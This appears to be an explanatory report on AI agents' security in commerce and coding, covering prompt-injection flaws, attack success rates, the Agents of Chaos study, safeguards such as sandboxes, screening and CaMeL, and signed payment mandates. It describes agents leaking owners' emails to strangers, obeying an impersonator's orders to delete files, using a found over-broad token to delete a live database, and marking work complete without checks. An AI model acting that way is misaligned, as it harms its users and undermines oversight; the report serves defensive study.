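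In June 2025 researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers. The security firm Radware found a similar weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users had connected it to Gmail. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published the details in September 2025. In January 2026 Microsoft fixed another flaw, in the consumer version of Copilot, after the security firm Varonis showed that a single click on a genuine Microsoft link could start a leak.

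Researchers found all three flaws, and none has a known victim. That is a better record than the coding tools have, but a leak of this kind would leave few traces.

### How often attacks succeed

Tests of prompt injection measure how often an agent carries out an attacker's task while working on the user's. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, used simulated email, banking and travel tasks and became a model for later tests. Developers now report similar tests in their system cards. The results depend heavily on the agent's environment, how many attempts the attacker gets and which safeguards are on.

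The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varied with the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, attacks failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reported. When the model operated a graphical interface of the kind people use with a mouse, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

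Agents have quickly become better at resisting these attacks since then. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that agent safety had improved most over Opus 4.8 in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who were allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

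The table also includes two results for the older Opus 4.5, one from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and one Anthropic published about its browser agent.

| Model | Target | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test with very strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser agent | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks on the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
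| Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 | General Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | General Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The rows measure different things. The 8.0% for Opus 4.5 is the share of all attacks that succeeded, while the 63% is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works. The two Gray Swan tests also differ in difficulty, so the fall from 63% to 2.0% overstates the progress. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more reliable because it uses the same test for both.

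Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time in ten attempts and about 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. Some tasks are probably much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts alone do not succeed on those.

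Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of browser attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Attackers do not choose at random, since they can study a model and keep whatever works. They also get more chances than any tester. If 100,000 agents read one planted page and one in a thousand followed its instructions, the attacker would have 100 victims.

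The good results also apply only to particular models. In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, attack success rates reached 92% against rival models of the time, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Those models are now old too, but an agent provider may still choose a cheaper, weaker model.

### People with no authority over the agent

An outsider can also simply ask an agent to act against its user. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied how agents behave when people other than their owners talk to them. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, two running on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on the open model Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

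The team counted at least ten significant security breaches. The two Claude agents did most of what someone other than their owner asked, including listing, creating and transferring files, unless the request looked openly harmful. When a stranger asked one of them to arrange a meeting with its owner, it refused because the request looked suspicious, but it gave away the owner's private email address while refusing.

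Another researcher pressured one of the Kimi agents by complaining about a privacy breach and saying that time was short. The agent handed over a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. A third test used an invented owner whose mailbox contained made-up bank, medical and social security details. The agent refused a direct request for the social security number, but when the same person asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number.

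Asking for approval did not help when an agent asked the wrong person. A researcher who was not the agent's owner had emailed it a secret and wanted the message deleted. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the whole email account on its machine. Before the reset, it checked again with the researcher instead of its owner. The reset cut off the agent's access to its email, but the message with the secret was still in the mailbox on the email company's server.

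One researcher impersonated an agent's owner by changing their Discord display name to match the owner's and opening a new private channel. The agent accepted the name as proof of identity and followed orders to delete files and hand over administrative control.

The agents also resisted some attacks. They recognised a prompt injection that was broadcast to several of them, refused to help fake the sender of an email, and turned down other attempts at manipulation. Polite, ordinary-looking requests often worked where crude attacks failed, which suggests that the agents judged requests mainly by how harmful they sounded and gave too little weight to who was making them.

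Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, and did not estimate how often they occur. The early-stage software often broke, and the team gave the agents far more freedom than a careful company would. But people do run OpenClaw on their own computers, where by default it can reach all their files and logins.

### Fake shops and fake agents

A criminal can profit from an agent even when the agent obeys only its user. If the agent looks for the lowest price, a fake shop can always offer it, because the shop never has to deliver the goods. Visa's *SECURITY AND TRUST* warns of counterfeit merchants built specifically to deceive shopping agents, with sites that may look entirely legitimate. Fraudsters are adapting the methods marketers use to get products into agents' results.

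An outsider can set up a fake shop that an agent then recommends to its user. The scam-detection service Ask Silver found sites impersonating established British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations, according to The Green Sheet, a payments-industry magazine. The magazine argues that the industry has put much more effort into verifying agents and buyers than into verifying sellers. PayPal, for instance, automatically enrolled millions of its existing merchants to sell through AI services, assuming that merchants already on its platform were legitimate. A payment token would keep a fake shop from learning the user's real card number, but the shop would still get the money from the sale.

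Besides deceiving a customer's agent, criminals can have their own program pose as one. On 22 September 2026 six large banks (Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank) warned of both dangers in a joint report, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. They expect criminals to take over or impersonate agents and merchants and to find new ways of manipulating people (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*, on the Russian technology site iXBT). They also expect a sharp rise in chargebacks and payment disputes. Details of a serious, previously unknown flaw in Meta's agent Muse came out at about the same time.

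The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) lists two practices that particularly worried the banks. Some agents ask for a customer's card details and type them straight into websites, and agents may steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks said their customers were keen on agent shopping but did not know whether they would be protected, or whom to turn to if something went wrong. The banks want agents to disclose their involvement in a purchase, and they want more openness about how agents reach decisions.

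An agent that types in a customer's real card number will also give it to a fake shop. Card-issuing banks are therefore right to complain about card details, even though they have a commercial reason to object when agents steer customers to other ways of paying.

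## Which safeguards reduce the harm, and what do they cost?

Some safeguards limit what an agent can reach, and these work equally well against mistakes and planted instructions. Others are less dependable because they rely on a person or a second model to detect a problem. Nearly all safeguards have drawbacks, usually setup work, delay or tasks that the agent can no longer finish.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

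In practice, least privilege means giving the agent a key to only the project it is working on. The agent can still do harm within those limits, for example by sending the wrong email from an account it is allowed to send from.

People often issue keys with broad access because that is easier, as happened at PocketOS. Keys also end up where nobody meant to put them. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched the logs of 45 coding-agent sessions and found text that looked like a credential in 16 of them. Agents had repeated secrets in their messages and passed them into commands.

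A key that expires after an hour is of little use to someone who finds it the next day. But a long task may outlast the key, and then someone has to renew it. Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, according to a daily.dev summary of its announcement.

Narrow permissions prevent agents from completing some tasks, and how many depends on how well the rules fit the work. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which describes a way to enforce an agent's delegated authority outside the model, reports that task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a much worse result for Progent, a system that checks each tool call against privilege rules. With command-line agents, Progent cut completed tasks by 64–75% for three of the four models measured, with no measurable gain in security. The researchers had adapted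 Progent to the command line themselves, and such rules are probably a bad fit for the command line because it can do nearly anything.

Permissions can also become outdated during a task. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes reducing an agent's authority when conditions change. If an agent's trading limit dropped after it queued a trade, the system would reject the trade. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker.

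### Sandboxes and separate test systems

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that confines an agent's files and commands. If the agent damages it, the user can delete it and start again. But many tasks need access to something outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Some products let an agent run any command inside a sandbox without asking the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

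Separating test systems from live ones follows the same idea and can fail in the same way. PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the agent could read a file containing a key to the live one.

A sandbox also doesn't check the code that leaves it. Khan and Kumar K S estimated that 23.4% of code-changing episodes ended without any independent check after the agent's last edit. An episode runs from one human prompt to the next, and a check could be a formal test or just running the changed program. The sample was very narrow, since all 893 episodes were in Copilot sessions stored on the first author's workstation, from April to October 2026. Software labelled the episodes, and the same author judged in samples of 30 whether the labels were correct. The 95% interval of 17.1% to 35.7% reflects uncertainty about the labelling but doesn't account for differences between developers.

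An unverified episode is not necessarily faulty, since the developer may have tested the code later. But the agents' progress reports were a poor guide to whether work had been checked. Of the to-do items that agents marked complete after an edit, 57.8% had no check between the edit and the mark. A deployer can address this at little expense by blocking the release of any change until its tests pass, though the tests can still miss faults.

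### Spending caps and permitted merchants

A spending cap is cheap and strict, because a bank or card network can refuse a payment whatever the agent outputs. Its weakness is usually how the user defines it. For example, a cap of $400 per purchase still allows ten purchases of $390. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulation in which attacks that split payments this way always succeeded when no limit applied to the total, and never succeeded when there was a limit on the total over a period.

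A list of permitted merchants should keep an agent away from most fake shops, since a newly created scam site would not be on it. The list helps much less if it includes a marketplace where anyone can sell. It also excludes unfamiliar shops with better prices, and finding those may be why the user wanted an agent to search. Users lose little when the list is used for repeat orders, such as groceries or computing power.

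Neither limit would have stopped the purchase of the non-refundable ticket. A signed record of the user's conditions might help in a dispute, but it prevents the loss only if someone checks it before the payment.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Delayed deletion works even if nobody anticipates the mistake, as long as someone notices it during the waiting period, which is 48 hours at Railway. The drawbacks are modest. The platform has to store the data for longer, and a customer who does want it deleted has to wait.

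A backup gives people more time only if the agent's credential cannot delete it too. The safest place for it is a separate account that the agent never uses. Someone should also practise restoring it. GitLab learned only during its 2017 accident that several of its backup methods did not work. Even a good backup lacks changes made since the last copy.

An agent provider can build similar protection into the agent itself. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design that saves the affected data before a destructive action so that the user can restore it. In the paper's main result, the system blocked 98.9% of 280 test attacks, but this measures prevention and gives little evidence of how well recovery works.

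Reversibility is probably the best value of all these safeguards for stored data, but it does nothing for a leaked file.

### Human approval

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

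People may take less care in a test environment than with their own company's files, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing prompts with automatic screening. Other evidence supports the result, however. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough to judge the action. In a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe paying less attention but did not always recognise it as it happened.

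An obvious remedy is for agents to ask for approval less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the request.

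Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the excess actions. Its members had mostly chosen "ask" over "allow" or "never", and they approved two-thirds of the excess actions the agent asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Seeing fewer prompts evidently did not make people more careful with the rest.

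It may help to ask users to approve a plan instead of a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, not danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

Clearer approval prompts also seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. The team tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each.

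| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

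Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising that information could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long to decide as with the plain one. Fifty such decisions would take almost half an hour, so few people would keep doing it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, proposes that prompts also show whether an action can be undone, so that users could save their attention for irreversible actions.

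### Screening inputs and actions

Automatic screening uses software, often another language model, to do the checking. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, has two checks. One scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions, and adds a warning before the agent reads them. The other examines risky actions before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so neither planted text in a web page nor the agent's justifications reach it directly.

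In Anthropic's published early tests, the action check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In the later experiment with paid testers, the check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

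Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against 72 prompt injections, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Screening made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's automatic review lowered the success rate to 5.83%, from 19.03% with full access.

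Screening takes extra computing and can spoil legitimate work. If a user asks for a translation of a letter that contains "Forward this to the tax office," a defence that suppresses anything resembling an instruction will leave that sentence out. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built 1,168 examples to test whether a system obeys such a sentence, ignores it or handles it as ordinary text. The most secure defences scored 99.3% on security but only 71.0–73.9% on fidelity to the text.

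A safeguard can block every attack and still stop the agent from doing most of its work. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports results on simulated banking tasks for a filter that restricts which tools the agent can use. With the filter, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks. Without it, the agent completed 86.6%, and just 4.3% of attacks succeeded.

Defences that pass fixed tests can fail against attackers who adapt. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that such attackers have got past twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

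### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, assumes that planted text may fool a model and prevents a fooled model from choosing the agent's next action. This protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the design with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

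1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees the email.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted.
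5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule, for example that messages may go only to known contacts. If the address fails the check, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user.

An instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the program has no such step and the email cannot add one. Planted text might still make the second model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison proposed the pair of models in 2023, but his version was vulnerable to this attack because it lacked the record in step 4 and the rule in step 5.

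CaMeL gives much weaker protection when the task is to make a judgement about untrusted text. If an agent built this way were buying a kettle, the second model would compare the listings, and a seller's hidden text could still bias it towards the more expensive one. The design also poorly handles requests such as "follow the instructions in this file", where the file is supposed to determine the actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that four independent systems left much the same cases unresolved, which suggests a limit of the whole approach.

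According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo tasks and performed the tasks about as well as other agents. Later tests confirmed the security but found a much larger drop in task performance. In a re-run for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with its rules switched on, but completed far fewer tasks. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded on one model. Both papers compare CaMeL with newer designs, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt it to a different setup, so their results may understate how well it can perform.

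*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median task CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an undefended agent. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the rules require too many user approvals, approval fatigue returns.

### What researchers have built since

Several newer designs are meant to recover the lost tasks. SecureClaw, which lets the agent keep choosing its next step as results come in, completed 59 of the same 97 tasks but let a small share of attacks through. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security for a design called Randori, which completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent.

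*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the planning model's whole program before any tool runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, CaMeL might let an agent analyse a security alert at length and block it only at the last step, when it tries to disconnect the computer. CaMeLoT finds the missing approval at the start and gives the planning model feedback on what to repair.

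Agents that delegate work to other agents create a new security gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that one agent can include text from a database in its request to a second agent, which then treats that text as a trusted instruction. A new version of CaMeL closed the gap by sending instructions and data separately. Across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it alone, and none with the new version.

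Ordinary CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points in one test, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The new version lowered it by a few points more. The restrictions therefore seem to hinder stronger models less. These models also needed the restrictions less, because even without CaMeL only 1.5% of these attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

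Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect in this way, because they normally look at the page before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps but could still exploit the existing ones, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice to get the agent to click on it.

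### Stopping one deletion

At PocketOS, a coding agent found a cloud token with overly broad permissions and used it to delete a live database. Each control in the table could have prevented the deletion or made the data recoverable.

| Control | Effect | Who could have installed it |
|---|---|---|
| A token that covers only the test environment | The cloud provider refuses the request | The deployer, or the cloud provider by making narrow tokens the default |
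| A token that expires after each job | The token no longer works when the agent finds it | The deployer, if the cloud provider supports it |
| A sandbox without the token file or a connection to the cloud provider | The agent cannot find the token or send the request | The deployer or the agent provider |
| Screening that blocks searches for other credentials | The agent has to stop or ask, unless the check misses the search | The agent provider |
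| Confirmation on the account holder's phone | Nothing happens until a person agrees | The cloud provider |
| Delayed deletion | The service may go down, but the data can be restored | The cloud provider |
| A recent backup in a separate account | The deployer loses only the changes since the last copy | The deployer |

The rule in the screening row already exists in Anthropic's auto mode, which is designed to block an agent that gets a login error and starts searching files for other keys. Phone confirmation is the weakest of the seven safeguards if the account holder gets many confirmation requests, for the same reason that other approvals fail.

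The deployer could have set up the narrowly scoped token, the sandbox and the backup before the agent started work. But someone has to anticipate the danger first, and small companies often have nobody responsible for doing that. A cloud provider that delays every deletion also protects customers who didn't anticipate the danger.

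## How can anyone prove what the user authorised?

When an agent buys the wrong thing despite these safeguards, the first disagreement is often about what the user asked for. The merchant and the bank usually never saw the request, only an order and a charge that may both look normal.

### Why ordinary evidence is weak

In an ordinary online sale, a merchant can point to several signs that the customer placed the order. For example, the order may have come from a phone the customer had used before, at an address near their home, after they had looked at the product twice that week. The customer also clicked "buy", and Mastercard describes that tap or click as the simple, visible sign of intent that commerce relied on for decades.

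When an agent acts for the user, most of these signs disappear or mean something else. Many agents run on the provider's servers, so the device and network address belong to the provider. The browsing history shows what the agent looked at, and the click shows only that a program pressed the button.

Fraud filters have trouble for the same reason. They look for purchases made in the middle of the night or far from the customer's home. Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (2026) point out in *Inside agentic commerce* that a legitimate agent may do both, or buy in rapid bursts like a fraudster's bot. All three work at Mastercard, which sells a solution, but the problem they describe is plausible.

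A card payment alone does not prove what the user authorised. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange that information. The bank learns the merchant and the amount, but not, for example, that the user wanted a refundable fare.

The agent provider often has the best evidence. Its logs can contain the user's exact words, the pages the agent read and every tool call it made. But the provider wrote those logs and may be the company the user blames. Unless later changes to the logs can be detected, the other side has to trust that the provider hasn't altered them. The logs also stay with the provider, so neither the merchant nor the bank can check them before the payment. The agent's explanation of why it acted is much weaker evidence than the log of what it did, as the PocketOS "confession"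 showed.

### The mandates in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let merchants and payment companies check what a user authorised an agent to buy. Its central document is the mandate, a digitally signed record of that authorisation. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given document. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to confirm who signed the document and that nobody has changed it since.

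AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers the charge. Each can be open, meaning it states conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, meaning it applies to one finished basket. The software project FARIGATE notes that early coverage of AP2 instead described separate intent, cart and payment mandates.

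| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Permitted merchants and items | The user, or the agent provider after getting the user's consent | The merchant |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The merchant's own signed basket | The same if the user is present, otherwise the agent | The merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on the amount, payee, card or date | The user, or the agent provider after getting the user's consent | The service that supplies the card, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network |
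| Closed Payment Mandate | The payee, exact amount and card | The same if the user is present, otherwise the agent | The same payment companies |

If the user in the flight case approved the ticket on the spot, the purchase would go as follows.

1. The agent chooses a fare, and the airline sends back a basket signed with the airline's key.
2. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software and not on a language model.
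3. The screen shows the user the details and asks for a fingerprint or similar check. It then signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the service that supplies the card, such as a digital wallet. That service checks it and releases a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline. The airline confirms that the user approved the basket it offered and starts the payment.
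6. The airline's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. The processor and the airline each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash of the basket, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, so a thief who stole the Payment Mandate for a $380 ticket could not use it to pay for a $380 watch.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that no one can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It therefore requires all checks to run in ordinary code, even when an AI agent represents the merchant. A planted instruction may still lead the shopping agent to choose a bad product, but the purchase has to stay within the signed conditions.

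### Approval in advance

Version 0.2 added purchases made while the user is away (Nawrocki, 2026). In one example from the documentation, a user wants two concert tickets near the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The agent must first repeat the task to the user, who then approves a set of open mandates and leaves.

When the tickets appear, the agent builds a basket and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so another agent cannot use them. The merchant and the payment companies then check the basket and the payment against each condition in the mandates they receive. If one of them cannot tell whether a condition holds, it can send the purchase back to the user for approval.

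An open mandate is weaker evidence of what the user authorised than approval on the spot. The user has approved only conditions, and software decides later whether a basket meets them, whereas a closed mandate shows that the user approved one basket at one price. A condition such as "near the stage" has to become a list of acceptable seats or ticket types before software can check it.

An agent could also use an open mandate twice and pay for two sets of tickets. The specification forbids an agent to present another mandate until it has received a signed rejection of the first. Payment companies may refuse duplicates, but the specification does not require them to. It recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

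What a signature proves also depends on whose key signs for the user, and AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer vouches for a credential that the user holds, and the trusted screen signs with it. In the other, the agent provider gets the user's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. A mandate signed the second way proves that the provider vouched for the user's consent. If the user later complains that the provider's screen was misleading, the signature will still be valid, but the provider that signed will be a party to the dispute.

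Many purchases will have no mandate. AP2 works inside a commerce protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol, which activates AP2 only if both the merchant and the agent's platform support it. By Forter's count, most agent orders now go through stores' ordinary pages. AP2 may also change, because Google has given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 as a foundation to evaluate and develop further.

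### What the other payment systems prove

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly shows merchants which agent is making a request, rather than what the user authorised. The agent signs its request to the merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. According to VentureBeat, the agent also states whether it is there to browse or buy, sends data showing whether its user already has an account with the merchant, and can add payment details. *Visa TAP Integration*, published by Legal Context Protocol, a project outside Visa, explains that the same private key signs the request, the consumer data and the payment data. By that description, the merchant receives the agent's signed claims about the user, but no signature from the user.

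Visa's protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth, a method for signing requests from automated programs, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*. Pogorelec reported that OpenAI asks merchants to recognise the same method for ChatGPT Wallet. Web Bot Auth helps only with agents that are set up to identify themselves.

Payment tokens limit what an agent can spend with. Mastercard's Agentic Tokens tie a particular agent to a particular user. Visa's tokens for OpenAI's agents are also tied to one agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. These tokens can show that the user once connected this agent to this card, but not that they wanted a given purchase. In March 2026, Mastercard therefore added Verifiable Intent, a framework that puts the consumer's identity, their instructions and the outcome into one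 tamper-resistant record. Mastercard developed it with Google, and it is compatible with AP2.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe built for Instant Checkout, also relies on a token. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes how ChatGPT sends the buyer's saved payment method, with limits on its use, to the merchant's payment company. That company returns a token for a single purchase, and OpenAI passes it to the merchant, which processes the payment as it would any other. A thief would gain little from such a token, but it doesn't record the buyer's other wishes.

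ChatGPT Wallet combines a token with the record of the user's approval for each purchase. The token has its own security code and expiry date, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

| System | The agent's identity | The user's consent | The exact basket | The amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | The agent's key, if the user was absent | Yes, as signed by the user or the agent provider | Yes | Yes |
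| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Only the agent's word | No | Only in optional payment data |
| Mastercard's Agentic Tokens | Yes, tied to a user | General permission; Verifiable Intent adds the instructions | Only with Verifiable Intent | The charge |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | The merchant deals with OpenAI | No user signature | In the merchant's order record | Within the token's limits |
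| ChatGPT Wallet | Signed requests, if the site checks them | Yes, with a security check | The items reviewed | The total reviewed |

### The refundable flight

The user in the flight case set two conditions, a price under $400 and a refundable ticket. AP2 handles the first easily. An open Payment Mandate can set a maximum amount, the closed mandate records the $380 charge, and any payment company can compare the two amounts.

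The second condition, that the ticket be refundable, has no obvious place in the mandate. AP2's built-in conditions for a basket cover only the merchant and the items. If the airline gave refundable fares their own item numbers, the mandate could list only those. Otherwise someone would have to define a new "refundable" condition, with a rule for checking it. Software must treat any condition it does not recognise as failed, so an airline whose software did not recognise this one would have to refuse the order or ask the user. That would have stopped the agent from simply buying this ticket, but it would also block many good purchases until merchants agreed on a common list of conditions.

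Suppose the user had approved the purchase in advance and the mandate included only the price limit. The purchase would pass every check, and the records would show a valid sale. The instruction to buy a refundable ticket would appear only in the agent provider's log of the conversation. With that log, the user could show that the agent had ignored an instruction, which is a complaint against the provider more than against the airline.

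On-the-spot approval can leave the user worse off. The sample basket in AP2's documentation includes the return policy "30-day returns". If the airline's signed basket said "non-refundable", the user would have signed a record containing the term they meant to avoid. They could argue that their screen never showed that line, but the signature alone would not settle whether it did. ChatGPT Wallet's approval record helps with this dispute only if it includes the fare's terms.

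A condition such as "refundable" is most likely to get lost when the agent turns the user's words into a mandate. If the agent leaves it out and the user approves without noticing, the agent's mistake becomes a signed statement in the user's name. This will probably happen fairly often, because people readily approve permission prompts.

### Limits that last for months

One signed mandate is also poor evidence of how much of a budget is left. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. A first purchase of $70 is within the limit and the next two may be, but a fourth could exceed it even though the credential is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. AP2 has a budget condition, but a company needs to know the total of the earlier purchases to check it.

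In September 2026, EMVCo proposed a shared service where payment companies could register what a consumer authorised and look it up before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo is a technical body owned by six card networks, including Visa and Mastercard. Its draft creates no requirements yet, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*.

### Evidence without a remedy

Luitel, a researcher who has studied data breach records, criticised AP2 in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). In his example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

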